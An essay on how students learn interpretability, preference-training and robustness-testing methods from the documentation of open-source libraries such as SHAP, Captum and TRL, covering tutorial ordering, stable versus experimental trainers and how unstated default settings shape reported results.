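# Learning and Teaching AI Safety Methods from Open-Source Library Documentation

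## How software documentation came to teach safety methods

AI safety methods are techniques for finding out why a model produced an output, changing how it behaves, and measuring how easily someone can make it fail. Researchers usually publish a method first as a paper, but people who want to use it rarely write the code again from that paper. They install a free library, a package of reusable code that programs can import, which already implements the method, and they learn the method from the library's documentation.

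A library's maintainers write its documentation so that others can run the code. Students and teachers also use it as course material, and some students first read about a safety method there. What they learn depends a good deal on what the maintainers included and what a teacher adds.

### Three families of methods

Methods for explaining predictions give each input feature an attribution, a score for how much that feature contributed to one output of the model. The SHAP library computes these scores from Shapley values, which come from game theory and split a total among players by averaging each player's marginal contribution. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes Captum as a library for models built with the PyTorch framework. Captum includes integrated gradients, a method that compares the real input with a reference input called the baseline.

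Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it favours the preferred one in each pair. Reward-based training scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face, covers both. It includes more than 75 training methods, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026).

Robustness testing looks for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a model to make a mistake. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox generate such inputs. A tester can then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly when an attack can change each input only up to a stated limit.

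### What a student types

Suppose a student has trained a model on a table of thirty features and has asked SHAP to explain one prediction. One line draws the result as a chart, with a bar for each feature showing how far it pushed the prediction up or down:

`shap.plots.waterfall(explanation)`

The same line can carry an optional argument:

`shap.plots.waterfall(explanation, max_display=20)`

SHAP's API (application programming interface) is the set of names, arguments and outputs, including the chart, through which a user calls the library. The `max_display` argument has a default of ten, the value the library uses when the user gives none. The short call therefore shows nine features by name and combines the other twenty-one in a tenth bar. The longer call shows nineteen by name and combines the other eleven. Both charts are correct, but a student who has only seen the short call may not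 know that the number of bars can be changed.

This default changes only a picture, but others change the scores or the trained model. Many people depend on such defaults without having looked them up. When Hugging Face described how other projects had come to rely on TRL, it listed "a shifted default" alongside a renamed argument among the changes that had become "someone else's incident".

Students mostly encounter calls like these in tutorial notebooks, which ship with the library and combine text with runnable code and its output. The reader runs a block of code, sees the chart below it, then changes a value and runs it again.

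### Four kinds of documentation

Not all documentation is meant to teach. Daniele Procida's *Diátaxis* (2026), a scheme for technical writers, separates tutorials, how-to guides, reference and explanation according to the reader's needs. The University of Szeged's *Writing better documentation with Diátaxis*, a page for students on a software course, briefly defines each type. A tutorial is meant to help readers learn and gain confidence. A how-to guide gives short instructions for one specific task. Reference is a complete factual listing of parameters, commands and the like, without storytelling or examples. Explanation discusses why things are the way they are, including the trade-offs behind a design.

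A tutorial on the waterfall chart would have the reader train a small model and draw the chart for one prediction. A how-to guide would show someone who already has the chart how to save it to a file. The reference page would list `max_display` and its default of ten. An explanation would discuss what the bars mean and when a reader should not take them at face value.

Real sites only roughly follow the scheme. The documentation for Hugging Face's *TRL* has sections for getting started, conceptual guides, how-to guides, integrations, examples and the API. The conceptual guides cover dataset formats, common questions about training and how to read the logs. They are useful, but they are closer to reference material than to an explanation of why preference training works or when it goes wrong.

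Students usually read the tutorial, judging by how the sites direct newcomers, though page-by-page reading figures are not public. Captum's maintainers recommend the "Getting started" tutorial as the easiest way for newcomers to begin. The reader trains a simple neural network on data about survival on the Titanic, uses integrated gradients to see which features mattered, and then looks at the importance of single layers and neurons. A student who has finished that page probably opens the reference when a call fails or an argument needs a value. Nothing in the work requires them to read an explanation, so explanations are the easiest kind of documentation to miss.

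Cult of Bits' *Structure in documentation* sets out the Diátaxis distinctions, in which tutorials and explanation serve people acquiring knowledge, while how-to guides and reference serve people applying it. The most common structural fault is mixing tutorials with how-to guides. This matters more for safety methods than for, say, a charting package. The writer of a how-to guide can assume that readers already know why they want the task done, so a beginner who uses the guide as a tutorial gets a working result without learning the reason for it.

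### Where courses use these libraries

There is little public evidence that courses assign these pages. The clearest university case is Florida International University's *CAP 6619* (2024), an advanced machine learning course on trust in AI. Its students spent the first weeks of term on research papers, several of them about variants of integrated gradients, and then did an in-class Captum exercise in late February.

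Outside universities, the training company NobleProg has an outline for a course on explaining deep learning, with a unit on using Captum and another library, InterpretML. The outline also lists SHAP as one of the methods that work on any model. The link between documentation and teaching is more direct for TRL, because Hugging Face produces both. Its TRL documentation points readers to its own "smol course", which teaches them to train models with TRL and other libraries.

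Other courses teach the method without listing the library's documentation in their published plans. The 2025–26 syllabus for City University of Hong Kong's *Explainable AI* includes "Shapley values and SHAP" as a topic, but a lecturer could cover that from slides alone. At the University of Cambridge, the recommended reading for a course with a practical mini-project starts with Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, followed by recorded courses and tutorials, including a University of Washington course by Su-In Lee and Ian Covert. Lee co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP, so Cambridge students who follow the list can learn about the method from one of its inventors without starting from a notebook.

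Public course pages that require students to read a particular SHAP notebook, TRL guide or ART example are hard to find. The practice may not be rare, though, because many lecturers keep their weekly materials behind a university login, and a published syllabus would not include a lab sheet that begins with a link to a notebook. The visible cases suggest that courses use these libraries for practical work, but nobody has shown how many use the documentation as the main text.

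A survey of machine learning students gives some idea of how much a teacher's choice of library affects what students use. In 2018, Beel asked students on a machine learning module at Trinity College Dublin which libraries they had used. Of 73 students, 72 had used scikit-learn, the general-purpose library that the lecturers had chosen for the lectures and coursework. Students could also use other libraries; 42% used TensorFlow, the most popular of these, and only 8% used PyTorch. Scikit-learn isn't a safety tool, but a lecturer who picks SHAP or Captum for coursework presumably has a similar effect.

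### What surveys say about learning from documentation

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives the latest direct figures on learning to code. Technical documentation led with 68%, ahead of other online resources (59%), Stack Overflow itself (51%) and AI tools (44%, up from 37% a year before). The 68% describes people who had been learning to code in the past year, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

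Developers have since come to use AI tools more for learning. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey from February 2026, designed with OpenAI and answered by almost 900 people, in which 64% used AI to learn. Experienced developers were about as likely to begin with documentation (30%) as with AI (29%), while 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers began with AI. Only 1% relied on AI alone, and 58% used it together with technical documentation, often to check its answers.

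In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which drew more than 30,000 responses, 60% of respondents named documentation as a place to look for specific answers, behind colleagues (72%) and the code itself (63%). This figure shouldn't be used in place of the 68% from the year before, because looking up a function argument is different from learning a method.

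These surveys cover developers in general, most of whom will never compute a Shapley value. They make it plausible that people learn safety methods from documentation, since developers learn much else that way, but they don't measure it. The shift to AI tools also makes such learning harder to count, because a student who asks an assistant how to run SHAP may well get a version of the library's own example without opening the page.

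### What download counts say

The download counts are at least for the right libraries. Hugging Face published its own figure for TRL in March 2026. The other counts come from third parties: PyPI Leaderboard's *shap*, Cloudsmith's *captum*, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* and ecosyste.ms' *foolbox*. Only the TRL and Foolbox figures are dated.

| Library | Downloads | Period | Counted by |
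|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12,311,483 | 30 days, undated | PyPI Leaderboard |
| TRL | 3.0 million | a month, March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Captum | 59,740 | a week, undated | Cloudsmith |
| ART | 27,716 | 30 days, undated | pepy.tech |
| Foolbox | 13,827 | a month, June 2026 | ecosyste.ms |

Demand for SHAP seems to be growing, since an older count in ClickHouse's *shap* was lower, at 7.5 million downloads a month. The gap between explanation and robustness libraries is far larger than any such growth. People and machines download SHAP more than 400 times as often as ART, so if downloads even loosely reflect teaching, many more learners encounter explanation methods than robustness testing through a library.

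Download counts may not track the number of learners even loosely. PyPI, the index from which most Python users install packages, deliberately shows no counts on its project pages, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains why. Counts come out too low when computers reuse stored copies of a package. Mirrors, which are private or unofficial copies of the index, can make them too high or too low, and some people run scripts to inflate them. The main fields the guide describes for each log entry are the time, the package, its version, the installing program and the Python version, none of which distinguishes a student's laptop from a company's server.

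Automated installs are a large part of the problem. Many software teams automatically reinstall every package and rerun their tests whenever someone changes the code, and the pepy.tech download count for ART includes those installs. TRL runs in production systems too. Two other training tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on it, and Hugging Face notes that many of their users therefore use TRL indirectly. These users may never have seen its documentation.

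Popularity also depends on the measure. In Hugging Face's own comparison, a rival library called LLaMA-Factory has 69,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub against TRL's 17,800, but only 25,600 monthly downloads against TRL's 3 million. A teacher can infer from such numbers that a library is widely used, but not how many people learned a method from it or how well.

### Why people learn from these pages

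The simplest reason to teach safety methods from software documentation is cost. In *Opening the Black Box*, Hanif (2026) describes rebuilding a machine learning course at the City University of New York without a commercial textbook. Hanif considers such books often expensive, quickly outdated and disconnected from how the field works. The new course uses open textbooks, Python libraries, public datasets and programming labs in notebooks, and Hanif wants students to work with real tools and data instead of simplified examples. Hanif names no safety library, but the same reasoning applies to teaching safety methods. Price alone doesn't justify choosing documentation over textbooks, though, because two of Hanif's main texts are free books, and anyone can read Molnar's textbook online.

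Students can run the code in documentation immediately, which a book can't easily match. One command installs SHAP. The Captum tutorials come with a model and a dataset, and where training would take long, the maintainers often supply a trained model. A student can compute attributions for a working classifier in a single sitting, before they could have derived the formula. TRL requires more hardware because training a language model calls for a graphics processor, but one is enough to begin.

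Online documentation can also be updated faster than print. Methods for training on preferences have changed so quickly that printed accounts soon go out of date. Hugging Face traces them from PPO, which needed a separate reward model, through DPO (2023), which did not, to GRPO (2024), which often takes its rewards from automatic checks of the answer. Small corrections also reach readers quickly. The 4 March 2026 entry in SHAP's *Release notes* includes a fix to a teaching notebook alongside fixes to the code.

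The robustness libraries fit this picture much less well. The latest ART release that pepy.tech lists dates from July 2025, and by June 2026 Foolbox had gone more than two years without a release. A textbook on adversarial examples could easily be newer. Even where maintainers keep the pages current, students may have an older version of the software. Over the quarter that pepy.tech covers, more than a third of ART downloads were of versions older than the latest. These students can follow a tutorial exactly and get an error or a different number, because the page describes a version they don't have.

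## Which methods a library puts in front of the learner

Even a student whose library version matches the documentation learns only the methods that the maintainers chose to write about. A beginner will probably work down the site's contents page as if it were a course syllabus. A teacher can therefore review that page as they would a colleague's syllabus, noting which methods it includes, which comes first, which ones the maintainers have marked as unstable, and what it leaves out that a good course would cover.

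### Captum's nineteen tutorials

In September 2026 Captum's index had nineteen tutorials: one for getting started, fourteen under attribution, one under robustness, two under concepts and one under influential examples. The only stated prerequisite is familiarity with PyTorch. Each tutorial has a short description, so a reader can count the methods the maintainers mention. The table lists each tutorial under its main method.

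| Main method in the description | Tutorials | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7 | Scores features by comparing the input with a baseline |
| Feature ablation | 3 | Removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes |
| TCAV | 2 | Tests whether a concept that people define with examples, such as stripes, affects a prediction |
| LIME | 1 | Fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input |
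| TracInCP | 1 | Finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction |
| FGSM and PGD | 1 | Change an input so that the model makes a mistake |
| None in particular | 4 | |

The order of the tutorials matters as much as the totals. The first four all use integrated gradients, on passenger data, film reviews and two sets of images. Feature ablation first appears in the fifth. The last three cover concepts and influential training examples, and a student with only one lab session is unlikely to reach them.

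The count of seven for integrated gradients is a minimum, because four descriptions name no method and a notebook can use methods that its description omits. One of those four, on California house prices, mentions only "a variety of attribution methods". A teacher who needs the exact number can search the notebooks for the class name `IntegratedGradients`. The titles inside the notebooks may give the method even more prominence. The description of one image tutorial gives equal weight to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but the heading in Captum's notebook is *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset*.

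Students who come to Captum through PyTorch's own beginner lesson get a similar start. The lesson covers integrated gradients, occlusion (hiding patches of an image) and a version of Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions a chosen layer relies on. It at least sorts the methods into those that use gradients and those that change the input and watch the output. PyTorch computes gradients automatically, which probably helps explain why Captum, which is built on it, leans towards gradient methods.

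Captum contains more than its tutorials emphasise. On the *attribution algorithms* page, the maintainers describe Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to estimate SHAP values. They explain that the estimate assumes that the features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the baseline and the input. Gradient SHAP appears once on the tutorial index, in a list of four methods that accompany integrated gradients, with neither assumption. A student who chooses it from that list could easily run it on strongly correlated features.

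Gaps are harder to notice than a long run of tutorials on one method, because a reader needs to know from another source what could have been covered. No tutorial covers counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. Only two of the nineteen tutorials explain text generated by a large language model, although such models are now the main concern of AI safety. None of the descriptions mentions the choice of baseline, or a case where a method gave a misleading answer or two methods disagreed. In one TCAV tutorial, the model recognises zebras by their stripes, as anyone would expect. Examples like this are good for showing how a method works, but they give students no practice in noticing when it has failed.

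Captum is a Meta project, and some of its choice of tutorials may owe more to that than to teaching. One tutorial explains a Meta model that predicts clicks on advertisements, and another explains Meta's Llama 2. This is not improper, but a lecturer designing a safety course from scratch would probably not spend one of nineteen lessons on advertising.

Captum's index also changes. The current list includes a tutorial on language models that take images as input, which an older list lacks. Another old list had a section on Captum Insights with two tutorials that have since disappeared, and a copy of the project's introduction at Ecosyste.ms includes a notice that the maintainers are withdrawing that feature. Teachers who rely on the index should note when they read it.

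### TRL's stable and experimental trainers

TRL's contents page is easier to judge because the maintainers put a test-tube symbol beside the trainers they consider experimental. Each trainer is code that runs one training method. After version 1.0 came out in March 2026, Hugging Face listed sixteen trainers, only five of them unmarked. A later Hugging Face list has seventeen, of which seven are stable.

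| Group | Stable at version 1.0 | Stable since then | Still experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online methods | GRPO, RLOO | none | Online DPO, Nash-MD, PPO, XPO |
| Reward modelling | Reward | none | PRM |
| Offline methods | SFT, DPO | KTO | BCO, CPO, ORPO |
| Distillation | none | Distillation | GKD, MiniLLM |

In an online method, the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores, while an offline method trains it on a fixed dataset. Reward modelling trains a separate model to score answers. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) teaches a model to imitate example answers, and distillation teaches it to imitate another model.

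TRL's "stable" label is a promise about the code, which follows semantic versioning, a convention that requires a new major version number for any change that breaks users' programs. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that the maintainers may change or remove anything in the experimental part in any release, and may leave its bugs unfixed.

Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing the effort of maintaining it against how much people use it. Some methods qualify through heavy use, and others because the maintainers find an easy way to keep them working. A developer builds a prototype outside the library, moves it into the experimental part, adds tests and a short example, and then waits until the interface has settled and users have shown clear interest. No step requires evidence that the method produces a better or safer model than the alternatives. Usage provides some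 evidence of this, since people tend to drop methods that don't work, but they also drop methods that are awkward to run.

KTO was labelled experimental in April 2026 because of the state of its code, which a student could have misread as a sign that the method was unproven. The method learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. At version 1.0 the maintainers moved it into the experimental part of the library, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* carried a warning that they planned to restructure its code to match the other trainers. They called its return a high priority. By version 1.11.0 Hugging Face had put KTO among the first examples that new users see. The current edition of *KTO Trainer* has no warning and credits a developer with the restructuring, and the documentation still cites the same KTO paper.

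The other promotion was less predictable. When version 1.0 came out, the maintainers named KTO and several distillation methods, possibly including GKD, as the next candidates. GKD is still experimental, and the distillation trainer that became stable is `DistillationTrainer`. Hugging Face's *Distillation Trainer* shows that the trainer's code was still in the experimental part of the library at version 1.6.0.

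The list also understates what the library can do. It has seventeen trainers, while Hugging Face counts more than 75 methods. Some methods are available only as a setting on another method's trainer. For instance, one variant of a method called APO is selected through the `loss_type` argument described on the KTO page. A student who reads only the contents page won't learn that it exists.

### The case of PPO

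PPO's position has changed most. It made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) practical for language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The contents page for version 0.7.0 of Hugging Face's TRL presented the library as this process, with supervised fine-tuning first, then reward modelling, then PPO, and listed DPO further down. As late as version 0.24.0, the key to the library's list of trainers had no symbol for experimental methods. PPO is now marked with one, and the mark stayed when KTO's was removed.

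Poor results don't seem to be the reason. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes a test on a one-billion-parameter model that summarised posts. A language model judge preferred the model's output 64.7% of the time after PPO training, against 33.0% before, which the maintainers took as a good sign that the code works. But PPO needs more machinery than its successors, including a second model that estimates the value of partial answers, and that probably counts against it under a rule based on how much work a method takes to maintain.

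A student who reaches the PPO page from a search engine could miss that PPO is experimental. The page doesn't open with a warning like the one KTO had, although "experimental" appears in the module names and the library shows a notice when the code runs. The first command on the page uses a dummy reward model because it is only meant to check that the trainer runs, so a student who copies it and stops there has run PPO without any human feedback.

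The loss of PPO from the stable list affects students who want to reproduce the early RLHF papers. A teacher can still build a full RLHF exercise without experimental code, because the stable list includes reward modelling and two online methods, GRPO and RLOO. But the introduction now gives beginners a different picture of the field. It presents supervised fine-tuning first and GRPO second, and mentions PPO only to say that GRPO uses less memory. The GRPO example rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, so the first reinforcement learning a newcomer sees in TRL does not use human judgements of what makes an answer good, which RLHF was originally meant to learn from.

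Evaluation is the largest gap on TRL's contents page, which has no heading about checking whether the trained model behaves better. Hugging Face once added a common interface for "judges", which compare model outputs, and later concluded that people had hardly used it because it didn't match how they evaluated models. Leaving evaluation out is reasonable for a software project, but a lecturer would have to add it to a course on AI safety.

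### Why practitioners use what they use

Interviews suggest that software influences which methods people choose, so the contents pages matter more than they would if people chose methods on their merits and then looked for software. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) is the broadest study. In a summary of that research, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell describe case studies of particular projects and interviews with 23 people who work in machine learning. All the interviewees used at least one of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

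The interviews pointed to three effects of open-source software. It standardises the field around a few tools, speeds up experiments and sometimes makes new kinds possible, and creates communities that produce, among other things, teaching material. Usability influenced which tools people adopted. Several interviewees had moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch because they found TensorFlow's original design counter-intuitive, even though it was more efficient. TensorFlow's developers later adopted PyTorch's style.

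Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell extend the argument from tools to research topics. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. Installing Fast Downward required some knowledge of operating systems, and most of their searches for help with bugs found no answer. They conclude that good tools have encouraged more work on deep learning than its scientific merit alone would explain.

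This is plausible, but 23 interviews can't show how large the effect is, and people aren't always right about why they chose a tool. The clearest example is also a choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow, which could train much the same models. That is a smaller step than choosing integrated gradients over a counterfactual explanation.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence on explanation methods. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, they interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations used them. Attribution was by far the most popular approach in that second group, and Shapley values were its most common form. Bhatt and colleagues give two reasons in their conclusions: Shapley values have a rigorous justification,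 and approximate versions are "simple to deploy".

One organisation in the study, which worked with banks on credit risk, had also compared Shapley values with other attribution methods and found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. This is a judgement about quality, but a doubtful one, because a correct explanation can still surprise people.

The best evidence that ease of use matters comes from influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples most affected a prediction. More than half of the organisations preferred them for that purpose, but only one had deployed them. That organisation, an insurer, wanted to show drivers which past customers had shaped their premiums. The calculation was too slow to use. The difficulty of running it was only part of the problem, because when it did finish, it mostly picked out unusual drivers who affected everyone's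 predictions.

These interviews took place before the end of 2020, mainly at organisations in one industry and research partnership. They concern Shapley values in general and do not measure what SHAP's documentation contributed. A review that counted the applied papers using SHAP would better show its popularity, but would help explain that popularity only if it also recorded why the researchers in each case chose SHAP.

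### Which way the influence runs

Popular methods attract library support, so a link between support and popularity is weak evidence that support makes a method popular. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that researchers' interest in deep learning leads people to build tools for it, and that the tools then draw in more researchers. They also accept that it is hard to say how other approaches would have fared with the same resources. Under TRL's official policy, maintainers promote a method to stable partly because people already use it, so stable methods would be the popular ones even if no student looked at the label.

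To test whether a method's place in the documentation affects its use, a researcher needs a case where that place changed for some reason other than the method's popularity. KTO comes close, because it became experimental in March 2026 over how its code was organised and returned within a few months. The KTO page links to the public models on Hugging Face that carry the KTO tag, so a researcher could count new KTO models each month and compare them with new DPO models, whose trainer stayed stable throughout. If KTO's share fell after the move and recovered when the trainer came back, placement probably affects use.

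Such a comparison would still have weaknesses. The move changed the import line as well as the label. This broke old scripts, which might explain a drop. The maintainers also restructured KTO's code, so a recovery could come from better software rather than its new place in the list. Finally, public models leave out most classroom exercises and everything that companies keep private.

An experiment with students would be cleaner. A lecturer could give a random half of a class Captum's index in its present order and the other half a version with concept methods and influential examples at the top, then ask everyone to explain one model's mistakes with any method they liked. Random assignment would control for the difference in popularity. The result would apply only to beginners choosing from a page, who are the learners of interest here.

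Ease of use seems to affect which tools people adopt, and probably which methods they try. It is not yet known how much the contents page adds to that effect.

### The case for letting maintainers choose

Some selection is unavoidable, and maintainers are well placed to do it. A beginner can't sensibly compare 75 training methods, many of which their inventors published with encouraging results. Hugging Face argues that new methods appear faster than any of them can become stable. The library would soon be irrelevant if maintainers refused all immature methods, but fully supporting every one would break dependent projects whenever an algorithm worked less well than hoped. Keeping a short stable list beside a longer experimental one is a reasonable solution.

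Students gain from it too. Many people have already run the stable trainers and reported their faults. A beginner who gets a strange result from experimental code may not be able to tell whether the method is weak, the code has a bug or they have misunderstood something, and the maintainers don't promise to fix bugs. Looking for the cause takes time away from the idea the lesson was supposed to teach. A lecturer choosing methods alone might also choose worse ones, and would probably favour those from their own research.

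Curation protects students from broken software more reliably than from bad methods. PPO is not on the stable list, although it did well in the maintainers' own test, and KTO was kept off the list because of its code structure. A method with serious known weaknesses could stay on the list for years if it were easy to maintain and people kept using it.

Students also learn from methods that failed, but when maintainers remove a tutorial from an index, they usually don't explain why. Hugging Face's account of its unused judges is a useful exception, but it appeared in a blog post about software design, where a student looking for a trainer is unlikely to find it. A teacher can supply the missing history with one research paper that criticises a method on the list, and can spend five minutes explaining what "experimental" means before anyone chooses a project.

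## How default settings pass from maintainers to students

When students call a method, they usually leave nearly every setting at the default its maintainers chose. Scikit-learn's support vector classifier, `SVC`, accepts fourteen arguments and requires none, so a beginner can get a working model by typing `SVC()` without choosing any of the fourteen settings. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when a result depends on one of those settings and the person reporting the result doesn't know it.

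### From the source code to the report

One of the fourteen arguments is `gamma`. By default, `SVC` classifies an example by its similarity to training examples, and `gamma` controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A maintainer picks a value, writes it into the source code and describes it on the reference page. A tutorial writer then leaves `gamma` out, because the lesson is about training a classifier and a call with fourteen arguments would distract from it. A student copies the call, swaps in a new dataset and gets an accuracy score. The score goes into a thesis, a paper or a product with the classifier's name but no mention of `gamma`.

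The maintainer had some reason for choosing this value over others, but the reader of the thesis doesn't know that there was a choice, even though everyone involved acted reasonably. SHAP's background data, Captum's baselines, TRL's KL penalty and the attack limits set by robustness toolboxes can all reach a report in the same way.

### When maintainers change a default

Maintainers sometimes change a default. Old code still runs without an error but may give a different answer. Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, looked for such changes in the Python libraries scikit-learn, NumPy (for numerical arrays) and Pandas (for tables). Maintainers of all three put a marker in the documentation when they change how an argument behaves. The researchers collected every marker, read the notes by hand and kept only the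 changes to a default. They found 93, of which 77 were in scikit-learn, 11 in Pandas and 5 in NumPy.

The worked example uses `gamma`, a setting of scikit-learn's `SVC` classifier. A short script trains `SVC` to sort about 18,000 posts from internet newsgroups into twenty topics. It fixes the random seed, so that chance can't explain a difference between runs, and leaves every other setting of the classifier at its default. The script's accuracy was 0.05 under scikit-learn 0.21 and 0.82 under version 0.22.

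Between those versions, the maintainers changed the default for `gamma` from `auto` to `scale`. The `auto` formula uses only the number of features, while `scale` also uses how much their values vary. The posts have very many word features with tiny values, so the older formula probably made almost every post look equally similar to every other. A score of 0.05 is about what guessing would achieve with twenty topics of similar size. Depending on the library version, a student could have concluded that this kind of classifier is useless for text or that it works well.

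To see how many people such changes could affect, Montandon and colleagues searched a collection of public GitHub notebooks for those that import each library. They counted a notebook as exposed if at least one call omitted an argument whose default had changed.

| Library | Notebooks | Exposed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn | 194,099 | 67,747 | 35% |
| Pandas | 348,899 | 73,469 | 21% |
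| NumPy | 584,995 | 738 | 0.13% |

The researchers checked 384 exposed calls by hand and found that 366 had been matched correctly. A few popular functions account for most of the scikit-learn total. The two most frequent cases are both arguments of logistic regression, a model that many courses teach in the first weeks.

Nobody reran the notebooks, so their exposure does not prove harm. A notebook's output can differ only if someone runs it with versions from before and after a change. The notebooks date from 2020, but 23% of the exposed scikit-learn calls relate to version 1.1, which came out later. Those calls could cause trouble only for someone who reran an old notebook with newer software.

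Some of the changes had no effect on results. In scikit-learn's random forests, `max_features` used to default to `auto`, which the library translated into a particular rule for each type of model. The maintainers replaced `auto` with the name of that rule, so the models stayed the same. Two random forest classes still account for 45,844 of the 317,648 exposed calls, about one in seven. Other changes affect only speed. The researchers judged that 58 of scikit-learn's 77 changes alter what a function does, but they left measuring the size of the effect to future work. The jump from 0.05 to 0.82 is one example, and the typical difference is presumably much smaller.

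The study shows that readers often lack the information to check which defaults were used. Montandon and colleagues cite an earlier count in which fewer than 14% of public notebooks came with a file declaring the library versions they need. Someone who finds a score of 0.05 in a notebook without this file can't easily tell which default produced it.

### How often people leave settings alone

Developers often leave hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training such as `gamma`, at their defaults. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022) lists this as "Hyperparameter Not Explicitly Set" in a catalogue of code smells, patterns that aren't errors but tend to cause trouble later. In the catalogue, an unstated hyperparameter is a sign of code that others can't reproduce.

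Mahmoudi, Moha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Local Patterns*, ran an automatic detector for these smells on 890 machine learning projects from GitHub. It flagged unstated hyperparameters in 315 projects, or 35%. The notebook study's figure was also 35%, but the match is a coincidence because that study counted only arguments whose defaults had changed. The detector can miss settings kept in a separate configuration file, and the researchers present its findings as places to review rather than as defects.

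Programs that call language models show a similar pattern. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 open-source systems. In 73 of them, its detector found calls that did not set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. In 72, it found calls that asked for a model by a general name, which the provider can later attach to a different version. If a student used a script that made both kinds of call to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, the refusal rate would depend on a temperature the student never saw, and it might later change even if the script did not.

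The researchers suggest that developers accept defaults while building a prototype and never revisit them. This is plausible, but a detector that analyzes code can't distinguish a developer who forgot a setting from one who looked it up and decided to keep it.

Many published papers do not say how the researchers chose their settings, though papers should be more careful. Four reviews in different fields have counted such papers: *Systematic Literature Review on Application of Learning-based Approaches in Continuous Integration* (2024), on automated building and testing of software; *Ensemble machine learning methods in screening electronic health records*; *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease*; and *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024), which covers social media.

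| Field | Studies | Said they used defaults | Gave little or no account of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated software testing | 52 | 10 | 14 (27%) |
| Health records | 145 | 14 | 42 (29%) |
| Parkinson's disease | 113 | not counted | 44 (39%) |
| Deception on social media | 36 | not counted | 12 (33%) |

Researchers who don't report their settings haven't always overlooked something. Five of the 44 Parkinson's studies, for example, used forms of regression with few or no settings to adjust. Defaults seem the most likely explanation for many of the omissions, but an omission doesn't prove that a study used them.

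Even papers that discuss tuning may not report the values they settled on. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 41 articles, 73% of those reviewed, discussed tuning for the model they proposed. Only four gave the best values they found for that model, and none gave them for the methods they compared it with.

Some papers don't even name the explanation method they used. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* covers 62 models too complex to read directly, such as large ensembles of decision trees. For 15 of them, the original papers did not specify how the researchers had produced their explanations. SHAP was the most common method among the other 47, used for 27 models. A reader who doesn't know the explanation method can't find out what background data or baseline it used.

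None of these studies covered students. Students probably leave more settings at their defaults than published researchers do, because tutorials give them working function calls and they rarely earn credit for changing the settings, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Why a default has the value it has

Montandon and colleagues traced each of the 93 changes to its discussion on GitHub and found a stated reason for 76. In scikit-learn, maintainers made 50 of the 62 explained changes to make the library easier to maintain, six to fix bugs, five to simplify its use and one to support a new feature. Three of the five NumPy changes fixed a security vulnerability. Like scikit-learn's maintainers, TRL's maintainers give great weight to the work of upkeep when they decide which trainers to call stable.

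Speed and compatibility also affect default settings. Thirteen of the 93 changes concern arguments that control how fast a function runs. Compatibility often discourages change. A maintainer who knows of a better value may keep the old one because thousands of programs depend on it.

Other values come from research papers. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the TRL documentation, makes these origins unusually easy to trace. For each method, it gives code with the settings that reproduce a paper, often with a section number or short quotation beside the value. The paper that introduced GRPO, however, did not state its hyperparameters, so the maintainers give those from the later DeepSeek-R1 paper. For GSPO, a variant of GRPO, three of the values come from a section of the paper, but the strength of the KL penalty comes from a comment on GitHub.

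Settings may also differ between earlier and later papers. The DeepSeek-R1 settings include a small KL penalty, with a beta of 0.001, while those for the later DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all have a beta of zero. These settings are meant for reproducing particular papers. A student who calls the trainer with no arguments gets the library's defaults, which may not match any of them.

A default can be sensible for a library's typical user and still be wrong for a safety question. A weak attack runs quickly, which is convenient in a tutorial, but it makes a model look more robust than it is. GRPO began as a way to improve mathematical reasoning, and a beta of zero may suit that purpose well. But it also removes the penalty that limits how far the model can move from the reference model, which matters to someone studying whether the training weakens the model's refusals. The maintainers may never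 have considered that question when they chose the default.

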